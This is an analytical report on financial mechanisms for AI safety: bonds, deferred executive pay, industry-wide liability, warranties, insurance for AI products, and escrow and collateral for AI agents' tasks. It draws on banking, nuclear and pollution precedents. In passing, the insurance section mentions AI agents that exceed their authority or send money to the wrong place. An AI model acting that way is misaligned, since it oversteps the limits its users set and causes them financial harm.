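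In this example, a manager causes harm with probability 1% when careful and 10% when careless, with the same delay in discovery as before. Being careful costs the manager £10,000 in effort, and the bank pays a bonus only if no harm has surfaced. If the manager's discount rate is five percentage points higher than the bank's, the cheapest payment date is just under seven years away, and the bonus costs the bank about £170,000 in today's money. Paying after three years would cost about £327,000, because a clean record at that stage is such weak evidence of care that only a very large bonus makes care worthwhile. Waiting ten years would cost about £185,000. If the manager is very impatient, with a discount rate 20 points above the bank's, the cheapest date is about four and a half years away and the bonus costs £380,000.

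A moderately patient manager should therefore wait longer for a bonus than 4.3 years, the bond term that sorts developers best. Extending the bond by a year from that point adds about 23% to its total carrying cost, but delaying the bonus by a year reduces its value to the manager by only about 5%.

A bank defers bonuses for less time when its bankers have attractive outside offers. It has to match those offers, so it can't save money by waiting for better information and paying a smaller bonus. It may split the payment in two, with an early part mainly to match the offer and a later part that depends on what has come to light.

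### When compulsory deferral backfires

These contracts serve the employer, whose interests may differ from society's. A bank's shareholders keep the profits from risky lending, while the government may cover part of the losses in a bailout, so shareholders may pay managers to take more risk than is good for everyone else. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a regulator that tries to correct this by making the bank pay bonuses later. Shareholders still set the salary and the size of the bonus, so they can still induce as much or as little care as they like. The rule leads them to choose more care only if it raises the cost of inducing care by less than the cost of inducing carelessness, and they choose less care if it raises the cost of inducing care by more.

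If managers have good outside offers, requiring a bank to hold bonuses slightly longer than it would have chosen reliably makes managers more careful. The value of their pay is then fixed, so the bank can induce more care only by basing the bonus on a longer record. A bank that wants careful managers would wait that long anyway, so the rule raises costs only for banks that want less care. If managers have poor outside offers, the rule could make them more or less careful.

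In the model, a very long minimum wait always reduces care, because a bank must offer a larger bonus to induce more care, and a larger bonus costs more to delay. Suppose a bank could induce modest care with a £100,000 bonus and great care with a £300,000 one, and a long wait adds 40% to the cost of either. The wait then adds £40,000 to the cost of modest care and £120,000 to the cost of great care, so the bank has more reason to settle for modest care.

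Adding clawback on bonuses does not help in this model. A bank that must wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on there being no failure in that time. If the bank has to match outside offers, it can turn part of the bonus into salary, which the rule does not cover. Clawback could make a difference only if it covered salaries too. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore prefer capital requirements, which make shareholders put more of their own money at risk. If regulators can't raise capital requirements enough, moderate deferral is a useful supplement.

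A regulator that sets the size of an AI developer's bond avoids much of this problem, because the developer cannot shrink the bond in response. The result applies more directly to rules about how developers pay their staff. A developer that does not expect to bear the full cost of a catastrophe has the same reason as a bank's shareholders to reward speed over care, and it would still decide the rest of its employees' pay package.

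### How British banks responded

Under the 2016 change, some senior staff had to wait longer for their bonuses, while their colleagues in the same banks did not. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compares the two groups at six large UK banks, using data from 2014 to 2019. Total pay rose more in 2016 for the staff who had to wait longer, which is consistent with banks compensating them for the delay.

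Before the change, some banks deferred a larger share of the bonus than the rules required. This extra share averaged only about 5% of bonuses across all staff in the data, and for affected staff it nearly halved in 2016. The longer wait therefore applied to a slightly smaller part of each bonus.

The pay rises may have other causes. Some staff may have been promoted, which the data do not show, and in the same year a new regime made senior managers personally accountable for specified parts of the bank, which may have raised their pay. However, pay also rose for affected staff outside that regime. The PRA and FCA later cited the study as a sign that longer deferral shifts pay from bonuses to salaries. The study supports this less strongly than they suggest, because it found no evidence that bonuses fell relative to fixed pay for the affected staff.

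The clearest evidence of such a shift comes from a different rule, which capped bonuses at twice fixed pay. When a banker's bonus came close to the cap, their fixed pay grew about 5% more the next year than that of similar colleagues, and their total pay grew at least as fast. Banks can evidently adjust the parts of a pay package that a rule doesn't restrict, as the theory assumes.

Sakalauskaite and Harris did not test whether a longer wait made anyone more careful. They cite research by Kleymenova and Tuna, who compared UK banks with other firms and with banks abroad, and found that UK banks contributed less to systemic risk after the first pay rules came in. Those rules included more than deferral, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to deferral. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Harris and others in which malus reduced excessive risk-taking.

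Deferral cannot make senior managers careful if banks cut only their subordinates' pay. PRA staff found that in 80% of the cases in which a bank applied malus, no senior manager lost anything. Some of those managers may have had no part in the failure. But if a stake were at risk in only a fifth of the cases that surfaced, the best cost ratio in the bond example would fall from 1.28 to about 1.06. The regulators now require banks to consider cutting the pay of accountable people further up the management chain.

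### Pay that rewards people for staying

Delayed pay can also sort job applicants by how long they are likely to stay, though not by how careful they are. *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market* (Salop and Salop, 1976) is the classic account. Applicants know better than employers how soon they are likely to quit, and employers lose money when people they have trained leave. A firm that pays less at first and more later can attract applicants who are likely to stay.

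Suppose one firm pays £50,000 every year, while another pays £40,000 in the first year and £60,000 in each later year. Someone who will leave after a year earns £10,000 more at the first firm, while someone who will stay for three years earns £10,000 more at the second. Like a bond, the choice of firm reveals a hidden trait, but here the trait is how long the applicant will stay.

A manager who accepts a long wait for a bonus may just be patient or have no plans to leave. Acceptance is evidence about safety only if the payment depends on whether harm occurs, and if the risk of losing it matters more to applicants than the wait. A careful manager with a large mortgage might turn down a seven-year bonus that a careless but wealthy one would accept.

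### The chief executive's money or the company's

A stake that belongs to an AI developer's executives could affect their decisions as much as a far larger corporate bond. In the basic example, skipping precautions was worth $50m to the unsafe developer and raised the chance of harm by nine percentage points. If 63% of harms surface within four years, a bond held that long must be about $879m to make care worthwhile for the company. But if a chief executive decides how much care to take and personally gains 1% of the $50m, a stake of $8.8m is enough. Some executives could afford that, whereas many companies could not post the larger bond.

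Executives may also know more than their company's owners. A board can approve the company's safety bond without understanding the model, and shareholders would bear the loss. If the head of the team that tested the model refused to stake a year's pay on it, the refusal would be more informative than the board's approval.

Impatience makes personal stakes less effective. When UK regulators proposed longer deferral in 2014, banks warned that staff value money less when they won't receive it for years. If the chief executive discounts delayed pay by 20% a year on top of any interest it earns, the stake must be about $18m instead of $8.8m. The carrying cost, k, matters even more when the stake is meant to sort safe developers from unsafe ones. With k at 20%, the best cost ratio falls from 1.28 to 1.07, so small differences in wealth or patience could easily hide differences in safety. A personal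 stake is therefore better suited to improving an executive's conduct than to revealing which developer is safe.

The company could also offset the executive's potential loss by promising to cover it or by paying a higher salary. A rule would have to forbid such compensation, including payments from a later employer.

Banks already replace the deferred bonuses that new hires lose by leaving their old jobs, a practice known as a buy-out. Because the old employer has cancelled the original bonus, it has nothing left to withhold if misconduct comes to light. In 2014 the PRA and FCA asked for views on four remedies: banning buy-outs, making the old employer keep the bonus in place, letting the old employer reduce the replacement bonus, or relying on clawback. Some respondents favoured a form of escrow for the third option, but most thought clawback more practical. Small firms no longer have to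 copy the old employer's payment schedule, so a manager who moves to one may get the replacement bonus at once. The FCA acknowledged that this could encourage risk-taking but judged the danger to be low.

An AI regulator could close this gap by holding executives' stakes itself, so that changing jobs would not release the money. It would then have to decide whether an executive who left should lose the stake for a successor's mistake. A fair rule would cover only models released while the executive was in charge, so investigators would have to trace a harm to a particular model and release as well as to a company. A few million dollars would still do little for the victims of a catastrophe, so a personal stake could supplement a corporate bond but not replace it.

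## Nuclear accidents and farm runoff: charging a whole industry

Builders, drillers and bankers lose their bonds or bonuses only if someone can show that they were responsible for a failure. That may often be impossible with AI. Criminals could plan an attack with several companies' models and leave no record of which one helped. A regulator could avoid this problem by making every developer pay when any of them causes harm. American nuclear operators already share the cost of large accidents in this way, and economists have designed and tested a similar scheme for pollution that runs off farms.

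### The premium that every reactor owes

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of American reactors responsible for the damage a nuclear accident does to the public, up to a limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. Each site must carry $500m of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1m in 2025. If the damage exceeds $500m, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a share of the rest, up to about $158m per reactor. Owners pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident, so it ties up no money in advance.

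Premiums from the 95 participating reactors could raise about $15bn. A possible 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance bring the total to $16.3bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would decide how to handle any damage above that. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than $90bn, while the limit for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be $47.8bn. Critics therefore call the Act a subsidy, while its supporters value the assured source of compensation.

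If an accident did $10bn of damage, insurance would pay the first $500m and the 95 reactors would split the other $9.5bn, at $100m each. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe the same $100m as everyone else, or about 1% of the $9.5bn. Owners have to pay at most $24.7m per reactor in a year, so the victims might wait four years for the full amount.

The premium would therefore do very little to distinguish safe operators from unsafe ones. If one reactor is ten times as likely to have a large accident as each of the other 94, its owner still expects to pay the same premium per reactor as everyone else. The extra risk raises every owner's expected premium by only about 9%. There is also no direct evidence of how the premium affects conduct, because no accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the most expensive so far, cost insurers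 about $71m.

American nuclear operators do watch one another, however. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants and shares good practice. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout attributes the success of this self-policing to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. The retrospective premium may also have helped, but its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of these other factors.

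### Charging each farm for the whole river's pollution

After a nuclear accident, everyone would know which reactor had failed. With farm runoff, an inspector can measure the pollution in a river but cannot tell, at reasonable cost, how much came from each farm. In *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, Segerson (1988) proposed charging every farm according to the total pollution in the river.

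Let x be the total pollution in the river, M the regulator's target and d the damage that each extra kilogram does. In the simplest version, every farm pays

d(x - M),

and receives money if the total is below the target. A farm that discharges e kilograms earns a profit of R(e) before this payment. The total is its own discharge, plus the other farms' discharges, plus or minus the effect of the weather. The farm therefore chooses e to maximise

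R(e) - d(e + others' discharges + weather - M).

The other farms and the weather affect how much the farm pays, but it always saves d by discharging one kilogram less. The farm will cut its discharge until cutting another kilogram would cost it d in lost profit. A regulator that could see every farm's discharge would want the farm to stop at the same point. Each farm thus faces the full damage from its own pollution, although nobody has measured that pollution.

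Splitting the bill for the damage would not have this effect. Suppose ten farms share a river, a kilogram of pollution does $6 of damage, and one farm could cut a kilogram for $2. If the ten split the bill equally, the farm would spend $2 to save 60 cents, so it wouldn't make the cut. Under Segerson's scheme, every farm pays the full $6, so the farm would save $6 by making the cut. But the ten farms together pay $60 for every kilogram above the target, ten times the damage it does. In the 1985 version, Segerson credits the economist Bengt Holmström with the underlying point that a group can have the right incentives if its payments need not add up to the damage.

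When the river is cleaner than the target, the same multiplication makes the government pay out $60 for a reduction worth $6. Segerson's alternative is a fixed penalty that every farm pays whenever pollution exceeds the target. A farm that takes more care makes the penalty less likely. To set the right penalty, the regulator divides the cost of a little more care by the resulting fall in the probability of exceeding the target. It must therefore know each farm's costs and how each farm affects the river. A farm that has done more than its share also still pays if its neighbours do too little and pollution exceeds the target.

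### What happens when people play the game

*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) tested the version with both charges and subsidies on groups of six students. Each student played a firm and chose a number that stood for its pollution, with higher numbers earning the firm more. Without the scheme, the most profitable choices would add up to 600. The target for the group's total was 150, and each student paid 0.3 for every unit above it.

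When all six firms were alike and the students knew one another's payoffs, the groups averaged 158 and achieved 96% of the possible gain to society. Groups with three large and three small firms averaged 170, still fairly close to the target, but achieved only 85% of the gain. Within these mixed groups, the wrong firms were making the cuts:

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable choice without the scheme | 125 | 75 |
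| Most profitable choice with it | 50 | 0 |
| Average actual choice | 35 | 22 |
| Average earnings (Canadian dollars) | 7.29 | 13.91 |

The large firms cut too much and earned about half as much as the small ones, though both would have earned the same if everyone had made the most profitable choice. Small firms could err in only one direction because they could not choose a number below zero. In sessions at a second university, where students knew nothing about the other firms, mixed groups averaged 197, and large firms were bankrupt in 40 of their 225 turns.

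Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, also found that group averages can hide individual mistakes. Changing the pollution level at which the tax began left average emissions the same, but differences between individual decisions caused more waste.

A more realistic game gave worse results. In *Impact of peer comparisons and firm heterogeneity on nonpoint source water pollution*, Wu, Palm-Forster and Messer (2019) had 192 students choose how much to produce and whether to buy equipment that reduced pollution. Groups of identical firms came close to the target. When firms differed in size and location, pollution was 17.7% above the target, and the share of the possible gain that groups achieved fell from 82% to 67%. That share rose to 78% when the researchers showed students the most efficient choices that similar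 firms had made in earlier sessions. A regulator of AI developers would need to know which precautions are efficient before it could offer such examples.

Few governments have adopted these schemes for real rivers, and Wu and colleagues name political feasibility and fairness among the reasons. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* describes the fairness complaint that people who pay to reduce their own pollution may face larger penalties because others have not reduced theirs.

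### A shared trigger for five developers

A bond with a shared trigger works like Segerson's fixed penalty. Suppose five AI developers each post a one-year bond, and all of them lose money whenever any of the five causes harm (some catastrophe bonds also have industry-wide triggers). One is the developer from the basic bond model, whose risk is 1% if it is safe and 10% if it is unsafe. The other four each have a 5% risk. As under Price-Anderson, two accidents cost everyone twice as much as one, so the expected losses from the five developers add up.

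For each dollar of bond, the safe developer expects to lose 1 cent to its own accidents and 20 cents to its rivals'. Adding 5 cents of carrying cost brings its total to 26 cents. The unsafe developer's total is 35 cents, or 1.35 times as much. That ratio is 2.5 when each developer pays only for its own accidents and investigators trace every harm.

| | Own trigger, every harm traced | Own trigger, one harm in ten traced | Shared trigger |
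|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer's cost per dollar | 6 cents | 5.1 cents | 26 cents |
| Unsafe developer's cost per dollar | 15 cents | 6 cents | 35 cents |
| Cost ratio | 2.5 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Bond that makes care worthwhile | $556m | about $5,560m | $556m |

A shared trigger has a lower ratio, but investigators only have to establish that one of the five developers' models caused the harm, not which one. It therefore sorts developers better than separate triggers do if investigators can trace fewer than one harm in five to a particular developer. The advantage shrinks as the industry grows. With eight rivals instead of four, the shared trigger's ratio falls to 1.20.

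A ratio of 1.35 is still too low for the compulsory bond in the basic example. That bond needed a ratio above 1.5 because permission to operate was worth $150m to the unsafe developer and $100m to the safe one. At 1.35, the safe developer would leave once the bond exceeded $385m, while the unsafe one would stay until it exceeded $429m.

A voluntary bond works better, because the two developers' expected costs still differ by nine cents per dollar of bond. If a $100m bond brought a benefit between $26m and $35m, only the safe developer would post it, provided that both developers expected the same risk from their rivals. But a safe developer that puts each rival's risk at 8% expects to pay $38m, while an unsafe one that puts it at 5% expects to pay $35m, so the safe developer is more reluctant to post the bond. This seems quite likely, since people who worry about accidents may both take more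 care and think worse of their rivals.

Shared triggers are a more promising way to improve conduct. A developer that cuts its own risk from 10% to 1% saves 9% of the bond whatever its rivals do, so a $556m bond is enough to make care worthwhile even when no one can trace any harm. But a bond of this size costs the safe developer about $145m a year, mostly for other companies' accidents, and permission to operate is worth only $100m to it.

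The regulator could compensate by paying every licensed developer a flat sum equal to the expected cost of its rivals' accidents, 20 cents per dollar of bond. In theory, this would also separate safe developers from unsafe ones again, because each developer's net cost would depend only on its own risk. With a $1,100m bond and a $220m payment, the safe developer would stay and the unsafe one would leave. But if the rivals' combined risk were really 25% instead of 20%, both would leave, and if it were 15%, both would stay. The regulator would need to know the industry's total risk within a few percentage points, and to persuade the public to pay AI companies large sums in advance.

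### Making rivals pay for what a bankrupt company cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the industry share only the damage that the responsible company cannot pay. If a catastrophe cost $100bn and bankrupted a developer with $30bn, the rest of the industry would owe the remaining $70bn. Friedman borrows the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. The responsible company would still lose everything before its rivals paid anything, so it would have at least as much reason to be careful as it has now.

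Sharing the bill would give a company's rivals a new reason to care about its safety. If four companies split the $70bn equally, each would owe $17.5bn, so cutting one company's chance of causing the catastrophe by one percentage point would save each of the four $175m on average. Friedman expects the companies to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for making models safer. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and charge riskier members more.

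A company that paid to monitor a rival would get only a quarter of the benefit in this example, so some free-riding would remain. It would also need access to the rival's secrets. American utilities could open their plants to each other's inspectors at little commercial risk because they mostly served separate regions, but AI developers compete for the same customers. A serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, yet *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that competition is pushing developers to neglect catastrophic risks. The shared risk to their reputation does not seem to have been enough to prevent this, though a financial stake in their rivals' safety might be.

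Trout also judged in 2025 that the largest listed technology companies could pay a $20bn claim, but that many AI start-ups might not be able to. Shared residual liability could therefore make the richest companies guarantors of the start-ups they compete with.

Friedman would make riskier companies pay a larger share, which could reward care. But the suggested measures of risk are computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These measure how big a company is, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The scheme also starts only after a court has found a company liable, so it covers harm by companies that cannot pay but not harm that no one can trace.

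### Joint liability for everyone who built the model

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (July 2026), spreads liability across the companies that helped to make a particular AI model. This group, which the bill calls the chain of development, includes the company that trained the original model and any other large developer that later made it more capable. Liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the full amount from any company in the chain, which must then recover the others' shares itself.

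Suppose one large developer trains a model, another adapts it, and the adapted version causes $5bn of damage. If the second company has only $200m, the first must pay the remaining $4.8bn. The first company therefore has good reason to check who will adapt its model, as an oil company would if it remained liable for the wells it sold. The bill exempts smaller companies that have never done a very large training run, so if one of those had adapted the model, the bill would make the original developer liable for the whole $5bn.

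Unlike Segerson's scheme, the bill does not make developers pay for harm caused by unrelated rivals. Under the bill, victims no longer have to prove negligence, but they still have to show which model harmed them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers' secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it hard to establish who is liable.

The bill also covers developers that release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or alter it. They would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or adaptation caused within five years. A regulator could use the same limit to set an end date for a bond on a published model. Otherwise, it would have to hold the bond for as long as anyone might use a copy.

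A five-year bond is still expensive. If the developers' risks over the whole period are 1% and 10%, the carrying cost of 25 cents per dollar brings their total costs to 26 and 35 cents, even if investigators trace every harm. Holding a bond for five years therefore weakens the sorting exactly as much as sharing a one-year trigger with four rivals. The bond might have to last even longer, because victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. With an 11-year bond, the riskier developer's total cost would be only 1.16 times the safer one's.

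Some proposals would instead reduce developers' liability. *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, April 2026) reports on an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Collusion and silence

Charging a group gives its members a reason to act together, which may not serve the public interest. In Spraggon's experiment, the six firms could have earned the most as a group by all choosing zero, because each unit they cut below the target brought them 1.8 in combined subsidies and cost at most 0.5 in lost earnings. Wu and colleagues cite another experiment in which polluters who could talk to each other cut emissions below the level best for society.

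AI developers that shared a penalty could similarly agree to hold back useful models along with dangerous ones. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements between companies, but it would have to exclude agreements that mainly protect profits. Spraggon also warns of the opposite danger, that a company might break the rules on purpose to impose costs on its competitors. A developer with plenty of cash could take risks whose penalties its poorer rivals could not afford.

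A shared trigger also discourages companies from exposing harm. If all five developers lose their bonds when one causes harm, a rival that publishes evidence of it would lose its own money. The rival would have a strong incentive to publish if only the responsible developer lost its bond. The regulator could let a developer that reports a harm keep part of its bond, but would then need a way to stop the responsible company from claiming this reward. Friedman's scheme has less of this problem because rivals pay nothing for accidents that the responsible company can afford.

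Even a shared trigger works only if someone notices the harm, so it matters when companies don't report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company also has not said whether it told European regulators about a breach of an Australian government health website in June 2026. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

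### Losses too small to sue over

Some harms are large in total but small for each victim. If AI-written scams took $20 each from ten million people, the total would be $200m, but hardly anyone would sue over $20. The model bill lets victims sue as a group, but only for harm that counts as catastrophic. Its threshold of 100 deaths applies to each developer separately. If five developers' models each caused 60 deaths in a year, 300 people would die without any developer reaching the threshold.

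Segerson's scheme suits this kind of harm in principle, because the regulator needs to measure only the total. For instance, it could charge developers according to national losses from AI-assisted fraud without finding out which model wrote each message. But these losses are harder to measure than pollution in a river, because fraud rises and falls for many reasons and victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The regulator would have to estimate how much fraud there would have been without AI, and any error in that estimate would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one.

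## Guarantees and escrow for AI products and agents

A company that buys an AI system usually finds out quickly when the system fails, knows who sold it and has a contract to claim under. A seller's promise to pay for failures therefore avoids a problem with safety bonds, which work less well when harm appears late and cannot be traced. Insurers already back such promises for AI. But these guarantees mostly protect the buyer, and a system that serves its buyers well can still endanger other people.

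### Why a reliable seller can promise more

Suppose two firms sell software that reads invoices and pays suppliers. Each year, one product has a 2% chance of making an error that costs the buyer $10,000, and the other has a 10% chance. A promise to cover that loss costs the first seller an average of $200 a year and the second $1,000. If buyers will pay more than $200 but less than $1,000 extra a year for the promise, only the more reliable seller gains by making it. The promise costs the second seller five times as much, in proportion to its risk, because neither seller has to lock up money.

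Spence made this argument about warranties in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) reached a different result for sellers that can offer full cover. Buyers assume the worst about any seller that offers less, so every seller offers full cover, including those with poor products. The warranty then protects buyers but doesn't help them identify the better product. The same happens in the example if the promise is worth slightly more than $1,000 to buyers and sellers can charge the full amount.

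Evidence from ordinary goods is mixed on whether better warranties indicate better products. Gerner and Bryant's *Appliance Warranties as a Market Signal?* (1981) found little support for this in appliances. Wiener's *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (1985) found that products with better warranties tended to be more reliable. Priest, in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981), argued that warranty terms mainly assign the work of preventing and repairing faults to whichever of the maker or buyer can do it more cheaply.

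A start-up's guarantee is worth little if the start-up can't pay, so many AI sellers need an insurer to back theirs. As with sureties, the guarantee is then informative only if the insurer can tell which products are riskier and charges more for them.

### Guarantees already on sale

The reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company examines how the seller developed the model and uses past results to estimate how often the model will underperform. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability. A seller can promise that its software will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re covers the customer's loss when the software misses one.

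Munich Re's *aiSure™* describes Barker, a company whose AI values luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the difference, and Munich Re insures Barker against these payments. Companies can also insure themselves against errors by their own models, or against lawsuits over issues such as discrimination and copyright. Munich Re considers this cover best suited to frequent, small losses. Coverage limits go up to $50m, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

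Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, offers up to €15m of cover. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the seller and customer agreed in advance. Mosaic sets the terms separately for each system, so a buyer needs to look at the target as well as the guarantee. A model that averages 87% accuracy with a guarantee of 85% could be as cheap to insure as one that averages 97% with a guarantee of 95%.

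Armilla sells a similar warranty, backed by Greenlight Re and Chaucer, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market. It pays if a product misses a threshold in the seller's contract. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* advertises the warranty as a "credible, third-party-backed signal" of quality. Buyers wanted broader protection, so Armilla and Chaucer added a liability policy that, according to Chaucer, covers legal claims over false outputs or a model that gets worse over time. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* puts the limit at $25m in total for each insured company.

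The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, ties insurance to its own safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that safer systems get better terms, because audit results affect both the price of cover and whether AIUC offers it. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the policies cover losses of up to $50m. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy this way, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The company's announcement gives neither the policy limit nor the price.

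AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The company selling the agent also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How much it would lose depends on its share of each loss, since other insurers back its policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems, which would separate testing from selling insurance.

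There is little evidence on whether insured systems fail less often. Munich Re, Armilla and ElevenLabs describe these policies without giving claims figures, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that the lack of a claims history matters less than it seems, because insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. Trout, who now works at AIUC, is more concerned that AI changes too fast for past results to predict future losses.

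### Insurers that exclude AI

Many companies already have some insurance against AI failures without having asked for it, because ordinary liability policies often don't mention AI and so may cover it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that an AIUC study found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies. Rosanes also notes that AIUC would profit from demand for specialist cover. Insurers haven't priced this risk, so having this cover isn't evidence of how safe a company is.

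Insurers are preparing to remove coverage for generative AI risks. ISO, which drafts standard policy wording, has produced three generative AI exclusions. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026.

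An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but doesn't have to. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead. An executive at ISO's parent company did not know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions.

If exclusions spread, more companies will need dedicated cover, and its price may depend on tests of their systems. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one such policy, which the insurer Cowbell will offer small American businesses from January 2027. It will cover agents that exceed their authority or send money to the wrong place. But dedicated policies have gaps too. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose,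 and others exclude systems whose workings the policyholder can't explain. A buyer therefore can't learn much just from knowing that a seller has AI insurance.

### Escrow and collateral for an agent's work

Annual policies are poorly suited to guaranteeing tasks that take minutes. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for guaranteeing each task separately, called the Agentic Risk Standard. For work such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. If the agent has to handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result, the standard adds collateral and optional insurance.

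In their example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, a $2 fee, the deadline and the test for success.
2. The customer puts the $2 in escrow.
3. An underwriter assesses the risk, asks the customer for a 20-cent premium and asks the provider for $1 of collateral. If either refuses, the customer can cancel or go ahead without cover.
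4. The customer releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator checks the receipt. If the agent succeeded, the provider gets its fee and collateral back. If it failed, the customer gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss.

If the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, the provider forfeits its $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. The 20-cent premium covers the underwriter's expected loss only if the chance of such a loss is about 2.2% or less.

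These terms should be good at separating reliable providers from unreliable ones, because the money is locked up only briefly and everyone knows which agent did the job. Suppose one provider fails 2% of the time and another 20%, and the work costs each of them $1.70. With the $2 fee in escrow, the first expects to receive $1.96 and the second only $1.60, so the second would lose money by taking the job. The $1 of collateral widens the gap, reducing the expected amounts to $1.94 and $1.40 before the cost of the work.

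Hua and colleagues tested the insurance part of the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter asked for almost no collateral on jobs it judged safe and nearly the full amount at stake on those it judged risky. Customers used a provider's past jobs to estimate the risk and bought cover if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time when it was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled the sum at stake. If a provider refused, half of the customers went ahead uninsured.

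When the underwriter judged every risk correctly and charged only its expected loss, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without insurance. When it charged twice its expected loss, they bought cover for 13% of jobs, and their average loss was 24% lower. The underwriter lost $1,412 at the lower price, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that it needs a markup. But by their formulas, the underwriter breaks even on average at that price, so the loss was due to chance. A real insurer would still need a reserve to cover such losses.

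The underwriter that attracted the most customers, who bought cover for 82% of jobs, failed to spot any risky jobs and lost $67,483. Insurance may therefore be popular just because it is underpriced. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is harder than designing the payment rules.

The share of jobs that failed also fell by 12% to 23% across the range of markups, because some risky jobs never went ahead. This filtering comes entirely from the underwriter's judgment of each job. In the simulation, a provider's willingness to post collateral depends only on how much the underwriter asks for, not on what the provider knows about its own agent, so a safe and a risky provider asked for the same amount would refuse equally often. The result therefore doesn't show that riskier providers choose to drop out.

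The simulation also assumes that everyone learns whether the agent succeeded. A bank receipt can show whether a currency exchange went through, but an evaluator could easily miss a subtle error in a tax return. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as defamation and loss of privacy have no agreed price.

### Pricing cover from an agent's records

Xu and colleagues propose estimating risk and setting premiums from logs of what an agent did, such as which files it read, changed or deleted. Their method scores each action mainly by how hard it is to undo, but also by how far the damage could spread and how clearly the agent caused it. An action that only reads data scores zero. The method then combines these scores with the value of what the customer has at stake, because deleting a test database may cost nothing while deleting a bank's could be ruinous.

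In a simulated market, a single price for everyone who used the same product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs and the customer's circumstances. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job under the single price and left, so the price rose toward the cost of insuring the riskiest customers, as in Akerlof's market for lemons.

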